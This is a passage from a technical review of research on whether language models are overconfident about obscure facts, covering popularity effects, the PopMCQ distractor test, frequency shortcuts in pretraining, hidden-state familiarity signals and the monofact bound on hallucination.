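Comparing subjects within a dataset avoids most of these problems, because all the questions ask for the same type of fact. Ni and colleagues plotted ChatGPT's accuracy and confidence against the subject's popularity. ChatGPT was overconfident throughout, but its accuracy rose faster than its confidence, so the gap narrowed as popularity increased. They report similar trends for the other models. This is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, but averaging could still contribute to the narrowing, because it inflates confidence less when a model is surer of its answers.

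They also calculated rank correlations between popularity and each model's results. Three of their measures of popularity nearly always correlated positively with accuracy and confidence, and co-occurrence of the subject and correct answer usually had the strongest correlation. For Llama 3 on songs, the correlation with accuracy was 0.52 for co-occurrence, 0.28 for the song's popularity and 0.16 for the performer's.

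Llama 3 and Qwen2 behaved differently on basketball players. Their accuracy correlated most strongly with the popularity of the correct city. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models often didn't know the player and guessed a well-known city, which would be right more often when the true birthplace was famous. (Grouping questions by the correct answer's popularity therefore partly selects for lucky guesses.)

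In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with the model's confidence than with its accuracy. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the subject can raise a model's confidence even when it can't answer correctly. That may be true, but the count is weak evidence because the two correlations have different upper limits.

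Confidence can take many values, so its rank correlation with popularity can be close to 1. Each answer is either right or wrong, which limits the correlation between popularity and correctness to about

√(3a(1 − a))

where a is accuracy. For ChatGPT on films, with 95% accuracy, the limit is only 0.39. Its correlation of 0.13 with accuracy is about 35% of that maximum, whereas its correlation of 0.21 with confidence is 21% of the maximum. Dividing all nine accuracy correlations by their limits reduces the count from seven to four, and one of those four is almost a tie. The adjustment is rough, but it shows that much of the difference could come from comparing a continuous measure with a binary one.

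The clearest case that remains after the adjustment is Qwen2 on basketball players. Its confidence rose somewhat with a player's popularity (correlation 0.15), while its accuracy hardly changed (correlation 0.01). It may therefore have been more overconfident about famous players than obscure ones, the opposite of the general trend.

The correlation between popularity and alignment should confirm this, but it is 0.126 in the main table and −0.126 in an appendix table. The negative value makes more sense because when about nine in ten answers are wrong, higher confidence mostly makes alignment worse. For Llama 3 on the same questions, both tables give −0.052.

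Alignment can also rise with popularity even if calibration is perfect everywhere. A perfectly calibrated model has an average alignment of 50% on questions where its confidence is 50%, and 90.5% where its confidence is 95%. Comparing confidence directly with accuracy is therefore more informative about calibration.

### When the wrong answer is popular

When a model hasn't learned an obscure fact, its confidence may depend on which answer it gives. In the first version, Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be more popular than the correct ones but appeared with the subject in fewer Wikipedia documents. For example, the wrong answer Coline Serreau appeared with the film *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* in only one document.

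The revision focuses on the answer that the model generated. It reports that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct answer or to appear more often with the subject, and that models are more confident in such errors. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern as smaller ones. The pattern would help explain overconfidence about obscure subjects, because a familiar answer could raise confidence when the model has learned little about the subject.

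The pattern varies in strength. On films and songs, the open models' wrong answers rarely appeared with the subject more often than the correct answers did, which agrees with the first version. ChatGPT's wrong answers about films had a lower median popularity than the correct ones. The results also need to be compared with chance, because a wrong answer picked at random from the correct answers to the other questions would be more popular than the truth about half the time.

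*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) provides evidence from base models, using counts from their training corpus. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, completed a sentence about Tim Mitchell's birthplace with "London" instead of "Detroit". His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did.

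That share rose to 95% for facts whose subject and answer never appeared together. Part of the rise is automatic, because almost any word the model associates with the subject will have appeared with it more often than the correct answer did. The overall figure was 38%, so most errors were of a different kind. Still, the study shows that a base model can rank a frequent association above the correct answer, and larger models had the same problem. Kang and Choi did not measure calibration, so their results don't show whether base models are too confident in these answers.

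On the basketball questions, ChatGPT tended to be less confident when it named a more popular city (a correlation of −0.21), and also less accurate (−0.16). Its lower confidence would be appropriate if it was more often guessing when it named a famous city. Qwen2's confidence rose slightly with the city's popularity (0.11).

Ni and colleagues measured confidence by average token probability, which may exaggerate the effect of popular answers. Once a model has begun a famous name, it can usually predict the remaining tokens more easily than those of an obscure name. A famous wrong answer would then have a higher average token probability than an obscure one, even if the model was equally likely to start writing either name.

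### Using popularity to correct confidence

If confidence is too high on obscure subjects, a correction that uses both popularity and confidence should do better than one that uses confidence alone. In the first version, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the language model's confidence, the popularity of the subject and of the generated answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. They trained the network on half the questions and tested it on the other half.

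A cutoff on confidence alone correctly predicted whether an answer was right for 78.4% of the answers, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The network with all the popularity measures reached 83.7%. Co-occurrence was the most useful of these measures, and a cutoff on it alone reached 79.9%, slightly better than confidence.

This improvement comes partly from checking the model's answer, not only from knowing how rare the subject is. If Wikipedia never mentions a film together with the director the model named, the model has probably named the wrong person. The check can also fail. Llama 3 correctly named Rob Epstein as a director of *The Celluloid Closet* with 99% confidence, but the search found no document mentioning both, and the network rejected the answer.

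Ni and colleagues also had the models rate their own familiarity with the subject, the answer and the relation between them on a scale from 1 to 10. Using these ratings instead of Wikipedia raised the average only from 78.4% to 80.3%, so most of the improvement depended on Wikipedia.

The revision also reports expected calibration error (ECE), which fell from 0.356 to 0.050 after the correction with popularity. A correction using confidence alone reduced it to 0.052, so popularity added almost nothing to the improvement from ordinary recalibration. This is compatible with the better predictions in the first version, because ECE does not measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones.

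The figure of 0.356 also depends on class balancing, which changes the mix of right and wrong answers before fitting the correction. In the first version, so few basketball answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2 were right that the network learned to label them all as wrong. To prevent this, Ni and colleagues kept all the right answers and an equal number of randomly chosen wrong ones. The revision also balances the answers. Without balancing, its ECE before correction is 0.513.

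Discarding wrong answers makes a model look better calibrated without changing the model. On the full set of basketball questions, Llama 3 was 13% accurate and 60% confident. On a balanced set, where half the answers are right, its average confidence would be about 66%, calculated from the figures for right and wrong answers in the table above. Its overconfidence would therefore fall from 47 points to 16 before any correction.

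A correction fitted to balanced data will also give confidence that is too high on the original questions. Balancing changes the odds of a right answer from about 0.15 to 1, so applying the corrected model to the full set requires multiplying its odds by about 0.15. A corrected confidence of 80% means odds of 4, which fall to about 0.6, a probability of about 38%. An ECE of 0.050 on balanced data therefore does not mean that users could trust the corrected confidence on the original questions.

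(The revision's account of how the models answered is also inconsistent. The main text says that they always chose the most likely token, while an appendix says that the researchers sampled answers at random from the models' probabilities. Sampling would produce more unlikely answers and could change both accuracy and confidence.)

Even without balancing, a correction fitted to one set of questions may not work on others. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested simple corrections on five models and three sets of maths problems. Fifty examples were often enough to reduce the calibration error on the same kind of problem, but the corrections transferred unevenly to other datasets and models. A curve fitted to questions about films could likewise leave a model overconfident about basketball players, because answers about players with the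 same average token probability may be much less likely to be right.

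## Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong answers

PopMCQ is a multiple-choice test that can include wrong answers that are better known than the right one. When language models choose a very famous option, they are nearly always wrong, yet about as confident as usual. Much of this pattern follows from how the researchers selected the wrong options, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that fame makes models overconfident. When the researchers varied only the wrong options, average overconfidence hardly changed.

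### How PopMCQ varies the wrong options

The test comes from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Its 12,210 questions come from four existing datasets, including 9,584 from EntityQuestions and 874 from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, some famous and some obscure. The researchers measured each option's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, then divided by the highest value for that question, so the most popular option always scores 1.

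They then combined each question and its correct answer with different sets of three wrong options:

| Condition | Wrong options |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Three candidates chosen at random |
| Popular trap | The three most popular candidates, all more popular than the correct answer |
| Reverse control | Three candidates less popular than the correct answer |
| None of the above | The most popular candidate and the two least popular; "None of the above" is correct |

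(Two further conditions are milder versions of the popular trap.)

Abdallah and colleagues tested 22 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models chose among the letters A to D. Confidence is the probability of the chosen letter after rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one. The length of a name therefore can't inflate confidence here, though it could in the questions about films, songs and basketball players.

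Averaged over the models, confidence was between 54% and 59% whether the chosen option had low, medium or high popularity. Accuracy fell from 45% for choices with a popularity score of up to 0.3 to 3% for those above 0.7. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the popular trap on MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 46% at low popularity to 57% at medium before dropping to 3.5% at high. Confidence almost equalled accuracy in the medium group and exceeded it by 49 percentage points in the high group.

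### How a calibrated model can look overconfident

Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 100 obscure basketball players, of whom 60 were born in Chicago and 40 in various small towns. If a model has learned only these proportions, its best strategy is to answer "Chicago" every time with 60% confidence. It is right 60 times out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated.

Now group the questions by how famous the correct answer is:

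| Correct answer | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 60 | 100% | 60% | −40 points |
| A small town | 40 | 0% | 60% | +60 points |
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The model appears to be 60 percentage points overconfident about rare answers and 40 points underconfident about common ones. It could not have done better, because lowering its confidence only for the small-town players would require information that identifies them.

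Grouping by something that the question reveals doesn't cause this problem. Let c(x) be an ideal forecaster's confidence on question x, which equals the chance that its answer is right given everything it can learn from x. For any group G that depends only on the questions,

E[correct − c(x) | x is in G] = 0

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the players' names or teams made a Chicago birthplace more likely for some of them, an ideal forecaster would already have used that information. If a real model is miscalibrated in such a group, it could have made better use of information in the question. Grouping questions by the popularity of their subject is safe for the same reason.

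Statisticians know the problem from weather and economic forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerator. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group, as a reliability diagram does.

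The same caution applies to counts of training documents that mention both the subject and the correct answer. Chicago appears in so many documents that, by chance, it will appear with an obscure player more often than a small town would. A study that grouped confidence scores by these counts would put too many lucky guesses in the high-count group and too many unlucky ones in the low-count group. Counts of documents that mention the subject alone, or the subject and the model's own answer, would not depend on the correct answer.

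### Why the popular trap produces overconfidence

PopMCQ groups answers by the popularity of the option the model chose, which is known without the answer key. This would normally be fair, but the researchers had already used the key to select the options. In the popular trap, the correct answer is always the least popular of the four, so it can score above 0.7 only if all four have a similar number of page views. In MuSiQue, only about 4% of correct answers score that high. Someone who knew how the trap worked could get every question right by choosing the least popular option, but the models had no access to this information.

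A model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence shows how large the effect can be. It is perfectly calibrated over all the questions. If the three wrong options always score above 0.7 and the right one does so in 4% of questions, about 1% of its choices above 0.7 are right, and so are all of its other choices. It therefore looks 24 points overconfident when it chooses a famous option and 75 points underconfident when it doesn't. (Real results are less extreme because some wrong options also have low scores, when one option is far more popular than the rest.)

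The researchers' main measure of popularity bias, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option, has the same weakness. It averaged −0.86 in the popular trap on MuSiQue. Every right choice there is the least popular option, so any model that makes many mistakes will have a strongly negative correlation. Falcon 7B was right 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, and its correlation was −0.87.

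The paper's abstract also reports that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. This figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on MuSiQue. The model got 69% of those questions wrong, and every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

### The same questions with random and famous wrong options

Comparing conditions avoids the problem because the questions and correct answers stay the same and each average includes all the answers. Making the wrong options more famous did not lower the models' average accuracy. Across all 22 models and four datasets, it was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse control.

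It did not make them more overconfident either. Based on the published figures for individual models on MuSiQue, average overconfidence works out to 17.7 points with random wrong options and 17.4 points in the popular trap. The 49-point error in the high-popularity group is therefore mostly due to which answers ended up in that group.

The table shows four of the models, with all figures in percentages. Judging by their names, the first three are base models, while Zephyr is an instruction-tuned model derived from Mistral 7B.

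| Model | Questions | Accuracy, random options | Confidence, random options | Accuracy, popular trap | Confidence, popular trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | EntityQuestions | 59.2 | 66.3 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 42.8 | 58.8 | 46.3 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | EntityQuestions | 45.0 | 39.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | MuSiQue | 33.0 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B | EntityQuestions | 55.2 | 77.7 | 65.4 | 80.4 |
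| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue | 41.1 | 71.1 | 43.0 | 72.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | EntityQuestions | 52.9 | 78.7 | 61.4 | 81.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | MuSiQue | 36.6 | 75.5 | 40.6 | 77.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfectly calibrated on average in the popular-trap condition on EntityQuestions. DeepSeek LLM 7B was underconfident on EntityQuestions in both conditions and slightly overconfident on MuSiQue. Mistral 7B, however, was about as overconfident as many instruction-tuned models. The prompts contained no example questions, unlike those of Nakkiran and colleagues, so some base models may have performed poorly because of the format.

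These averages could still hide a bias toward famous names if the lower plausibility of those names offset it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the most popular candidates are sometimes irrelevant to the question and easy to rule out, which would explain why accuracy often rose in the trap.

The reverse control, in which every wrong option is meant to be less popular than the correct answer, should help separate the two, but many of its questions don't meet that definition. If a question had too few such options, the researchers used the baseline version instead. This must have happened often, because on MuSiQue the chosen options were on average slightly more popular than the correct answers.

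### Evidence that fame attracts models

More capable models lost accuracy when the wrong options were famous. Abdallah and colleagues tested five models through APIs, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, on the 874 MuSiQue questions. All five scored at least 5.6 points lower in the popular trap than with random wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. The standard error of such a difference is at most about 2.3 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not measure the models' confidence, so it is unknown whether the models became more overconfident.

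The models also showed some preference for famous names on the none-of-the-above questions. All three names are wrong, so the correct answer's popularity can't affect the choice between them. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the two obscure names 55% of the time, or about 27% each. This is a modest advantage for the famous name, although it may also have seemed slightly more plausible. The bigger problem was that the models chose the correct answer, "None of the above", only 11% of the time.

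Abdallah and colleagues also tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of errors in the trap. They first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without any options, then looked at how the models did in the trap on the questions they had answered correctly. The models chose the right option only a little over half the time.

The fame of the wrong options may not have caused these errors. The researchers don't report how often the models chose correctly on the same facts when the wrong options were random. In 99.8% of the errors, the chosen option was more popular than the correct answer, but this isn't evidence that fame mattered, because all the wrong options were more popular. Gemma 2 9B was right on 33.5% of the facts it could recall and on 33.6% of all these questions. If knowing the answer made no difference, the model was probably having trouble with the multiple-choice format.

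Of the questions that models missed in the trap, they answered about 29% correctly in the reverse control, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Average accuracy on MuSiQue was slightly lower in the reverse control than in the trap, so at least as many MuSiQue answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Lowering the probability of famous options

PopDebias, the researchers' proposed correction, reduces the probability of each option according to its popularity. A small regression model first estimates how strongly popularity is distorting the answer, using the options' popularity scores and the model's confidence. Call this estimate b. Each option's probability is then multiplied by

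1 − b × (popularity of the option) / (popularity of the most popular option)

The method rescales the results to sum to one and moves them somewhat closer to equal. In the paper's example, a model gives 40% to a famous wrong option and 20% to the correct one, which is the least popular of the four. When b is 0.73, these become 23% and 28%, and the model's answer changes to the correct one.

In the popular trap, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. It does not need the correct answers to the questions it is applied to, but its regression model learns from a sample with known answers, by default 10% of the data. Penalizing popularity is bound to help in this setting because the right answer is always the least popular option, and choosing that option every time would score 100%. With random wrong options, the gain was 7.2 points. Even this gain may partly reflect how the test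 was built, because the correct answers are mostly obscure and GPT-4o was instructed to include many famous candidates.

Calibration improved mainly because the models got more questions right. For Llama 3 8B in the popular trap on EntityQuestions, ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.064. The model's average confidence barely changed, from 83.6% to 82.8%, while its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. The same correction could make calibration worse on a test whose right answers are usually famous.

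### Frequency as a shortcut in OLMo-2

Favouring a frequently mentioned name can also be a sensible guess. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how base models learn to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text of the OLMo-2 models. Across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between the logarithms of area and number of mentions is 0.62. If the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution, the more frequently mentioned country is the larger one in about

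1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 71%

of pairs. The shortcut fails for France and Brazil, because France has about 212 million mentions and Brazil only 67 million.

To find out what a model relied on, the researchers tried to predict its choices from the two countries' mention counts, their order in the question and their true areas. They removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. They repeated this on versions of each model saved during pretraining.

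The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 relied on frequency at its earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, and was 67% accurate. It then began to choose answers by their position in the question, such as the first country mentioned, and its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, after 26 billion tokens. It started to rely on the countries' actual areas only at around one trillion tokens, and finished at 74%. The 32-billion-parameter version began relying on area at about 400 billion tokens, while the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never did.

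These results don't prove that the training text caused the early reliance on frequency, so Chan and colleagues also trained small models with 163 million parameters on text they could control. In ordinary text, a few countries account for most mentions. When they selected text in which all the countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the added practice sentences, which stated which of two countries was larger. The models also learned to compare areas soonest with this fully balanced data.

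The amount of practice also mattered, but only after the frequency phase. That phase peaked after about 200 training steps and looked the same whether practice sentences made up none of the training data or 1% of it. With no practice sentences or only 0.01%, the models then began to favour a position and kept doing so. With 0.1%, they began to compare areas after about 2,500 steps. With 1%, they did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the position phase. They could also compare pairs of countries that the researchers had left out of the practice sentences, so they had not just memorized the answers.

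The birthplace example suggests how to interpret Chan and colleagues' results, although they did not measure calibration. A model that always chose the more frequently mentioned country with 71% confidence would be calibrated over all the pairs. It would be 71 points overconfident on pairs like France and Brazil, where that choice is wrong, and 29 points underconfident on the rest, where it is right. The small models trained on ordinary text remained more accurate throughout training when the correct country was the more frequent one. We would expect some difference of this kind from a model that sensibly used frequency as an imperfect clue.

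The early models did not use the clue sensibly. Chan and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on the reverse of each of nine comparisons, such as which country is smaller or which person was born earlier. In eight of the nine reversed tasks, the model's earliest checkpoint relied mainly on frequency, although the more frequent name was usually wrong. An ideal forecaster would have switched to the less frequent country when the question said "smaller".

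## Signs inside Llama 3 that a subject is unfamiliar

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the base version of Llama 3 8B processes questions about unfamiliar people measurably differently from questions about familiar ones, and that its output probabilities are more spread out when the person is unfamiliar. A model can lower its confidence on rare facts only if it has a signal of this kind. The paper also found errors that lack this signal, mostly about better-known people.

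### Two kinds of error

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated error, because the wrong answer draws on a real link to the subject. If a model has learned nothing about a person, it may name a city with no link to them, which is an unassociated error.

Llama completed 12,293 statements about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, always choosing the most likely next token. It was right in 3,506 cases. To classify the errors, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, so the model had to complete the statement with almost no information about who the person was.

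They then measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

This method probably also sorts errors by confidence. Suppose the name raises the probability of one answer from almost zero and leaves the other answers in the same proportions. Hiding the name then produces a divergence of 0.76 if the model had given that answer 90%, but only 0.11 if it had given it 20%. Confident errors were therefore more likely to be labelled as associated, which may partly explain why they later proved hard to detect.

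### Popularity of the subject

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows the results for the least and most popular groups. The last row and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
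| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| All three groups | 29% | 11% | 60% | 16% |

If the groups were equally large, these totals would mean that about 29% of answers for the middle group were correct, 19% were associated errors and 52% were unassociated errors. Associated errors might then be most common for people of moderate fame.

Excluding the unassociated errors, about 80% of answers were correct in both the low group (5 out of 6) and the high group (52 out of 66). This suggests that when Llama has a strong association, it may be about as reliable for obscure people as for famous ones. A model that was confident only in such cases would need little further correction for popularity. The comparison is rough because the low-group percentages are small and rounded, and the researchers did not check whether each correct answer depended on the person's name.

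### Differences in the hidden states

For the three kinds of answer, Cheang and colleagues compared the hidden states that each layer computes for individual tokens.

In the middle layers, the hidden states for the person's name were about 5% smaller in magnitude for unassociated errors than for correct answers. Less information also passed from the name to the last token of the statement, where the model predicts its answer. For associated errors, both measures were close to their values for correct answers.

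In the early layers, the hidden states at the last token were very similar across people, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two states point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to 0.5 among unassociated errors. In the unassociated errors, where there was little information about the person, the states apparently still reflected mostly the wording that the prompts shared.

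The output probabilities changed too, concentrating on a few answers when Llama was right or made an associated error and spreading over many when it made an unassociated error. So in this base model, unfamiliarity with a subject affects the output probabilities in the direction that calibration requires.

### How well each kind of error can be detected

The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell correct answers from errors, using 1,000 examples of each. They also tested signals that don't require access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer and a random error in the right order, which would be 50% for guessing.

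| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 93% | 69% |
| Attention to the person's name | 92% | 58% |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 91% | 65% |
| Person's page views | 87% | 48% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 86% | 49% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 84% | 62% |

The hardest errors to detect are thus more common among better-known subjects, while nearly all errors about very obscure people are the detectable kind. But even in the most popular group, unassociated errors outnumbered associated ones by 34 to 14.

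Page views alone reached 87% on unassociated errors, so the classifiers may largely be recognizing obscure people instead of wrong answers. Within the least popular group, it could be much harder to pick out the 5% of answers that are correct. A model that gave every answer in that group 5% confidence would be calibrated on it, but users could not tell which answers to trust.

Training the model to refuse also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. After learning to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate on new questions of that kind rose only to 33%.

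*When the Wrong Key Wins* notes that a model can still answer confidently and consistently when its stored knowledge is wrong, and recommends checking such answers against external evidence.

### Why a signal is not the same as calibration

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers, not on whether its values match accuracy. Token probabilities could not separate Llama's associated errors from its correct answers, but this does not show that Llama was overconfident. There were 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors, so 71% of the combined answers were correct. If Llama had assigned each of them 71% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 50%. If it had assigned each of them 95% confidence, its AUROC would still have been 50%, but it would have been overconfident by 24 points.

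A model may also have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar but lower its confidence too little, or not use the signal at all. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve instruction-tuned models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, classifiers could separate real from invented names using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Yet Qwen3-14B still answered the questions about obscure subjects. Even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct.

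Only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer without special prompting or training. Brzezinka could raise its refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower those on unknown names from 73% to zero, by shifting the model's hidden states at one layer along a direction associated with familiarity. The familiarity signal can therefore affect behaviour, but its effect probably depends on the model's later training.

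Models also separate invented names from real ones more easily than they rank real names by obscurity. Among real names, the correlation between the familiarity score and page views was at most 0.11 in the Gemma and Qwen models, but between 0.28 and 0.57 in models adapted to Polish. One of the adapted models was built on Mistral-NeMo-12B, and further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. If a model was trained on too little text about a group of subjects, its familiarity score may therefore separate real names from invented ones without being a usable measure of how much the model learned about each subject.

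Other evidence also suggests that base models already contain familiarity signals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film. The researchers trained the autoencoders on a base model, but shifting the chat version's hidden states along the same directions changed which questions it refused to answer. Chat training apparently reused a mechanism from pretraining.

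Such signals may not work equally well for every kind of question. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were right 76% of the time on both PopQA and TriviaQA, but only 59% on Natural Questions. Classifiers trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another, although some worked across sets of factual questions. It may therefore be hard to learn a single correction for unfamiliarity that works for all kinds of questions.

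Hidden states may also add little to what can be observed from outside the model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to recall the identifiers of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses. Adding hidden states to an error detector that already used the question, the answer, token probabilities and repeated samples raised its AUROC by only 0.4 percentage points. The detector had little room to improve, since the identifier alone often revealed whether it was invented.

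*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) found that in six instruction-tuned models, perplexity was also generally higher for the names of rare entities, though perplexity does not measure confidence in an answer.

### Calibration on relational facts

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured the calibration of 16 pretrained models on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. Ten were base models, and six were masked models, which learn to fill in missing words.

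For each fact, the researchers inserted every possible answer into the same sentence and calculated the sentence's probability. After rescaling these probabilities to sum to one, they used three measures of confidence:

- The first is the probability of the top answer.
- The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the top two answers.
- The third uses five wordings of the sentence. It averages the final answer's probability over them, counting zero for any wording that produced a different answer.

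The table shows six of the models. Calibration error is in percentage points and is calculated like ECE, but with an equal number of answers in each bin. The last column uses the version of the third measure that takes the least confident of the top five answers as the final answer.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Error, top probability | Error, margin | Error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
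| Gemma 7B | Base | 62% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | Base | 43% | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Base | 25% | 24.0 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 | Base | 13% | 29.5 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa large | Masked | 21% | 44.1 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| BERT base | Masked | 18% | 45.4 | 29.5 | 21.8 |

Most of the models were overconfident when the top probability was used as the measure of confidence. The base models that knew the fewest facts were generally the worst calibrated, as one would expect if models were overconfident about facts they had not learned. In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues, who used repeated sampling, found that calibration error did not depend on a base model's size.

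The margin and the average over wordings reduce overconfidence partly by lowering every score. If the top two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the margin is 20%. Counting disagreements as zero also lowers the average. These measures can therefore improve calibration without being any better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

The dataset may also make the models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. It comes from *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), which balances the facts so that each possible answer to a type of question is correct equally often. If 80% of the people mentioned in ordinary text died in one country and 20% in another, a model that has learned only this would predict the first country with 80% confidence and be calibrated on a typical sample of people. On a balanced test, it would be right half the time and look 30 points overconfident.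 Small models presumably rely on such base rates more often, because they have learned fewer individual facts.

The number of options also matters. The ten base models' average error for the top probability was 47.5 points on a second dataset with only four options per question, compared with 21.3 on BEAR. Kissling and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the number of options. When they reduced some BEAR questions to five options, models with similar accuracy had similar errors on the two datasets.

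Kissling and colleagues report calibration by model, confidence measure and number of options, but not by the popularity of the facts. Even that breakdown would provide little evidence about the least popular facts, because Wiland and colleagues favored entities with Wikipedia pages in several languages when choosing the facts, so that a model could plausibly have seen them outside Wikipedia. This excludes many of the obscure people for whom Llama 3 showed the clearest signs of unfamiliarity.

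## Facts that appear only once in the training data

A base model can make many false statements about rare facts without being overconfident in any of them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that reproduces the frequencies of true statements well enough must generate plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations, at a rate close to its monofact rate. The monofact rate is the fraction of its training facts that appear exactly once. They also call this matching of frequencies calibration, but it concerns how often a model generates a statement, not how confident it is in its answer to a question. Their theorem therefore helps explain why models make errors about rare facts, but not whether they are overconfident about them.

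### Estimating what a sample has missed

The monofact rate estimates how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 50 species appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 5%. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

This works because a bird on the list is the only one of its species exactly when its species would be new to a list of the other 999. The share of birds that are the only one of their species therefore estimates how often one more bird would add a new species to a list of 999, and the chance is almost the same for a list of 1,000.

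In symbols, let p_i be the probability that a random document states fact i, and let n be the number of documents. Then

expected share of unseen facts in future documents = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

expected monofact rate = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i, which is close to 1 for any rare fact. The typical error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the frequencies are.

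The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of documents, not by the number of different facts. Suppose ten documents each state one fact. One fact appears five times, another appears three times, and two appear once each. Half of the four different facts appear only once, but the monofact rate is 2/10, or 20%.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts the data lacks. A model could memorize all the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

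### Kalai and Vempala's bound

With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

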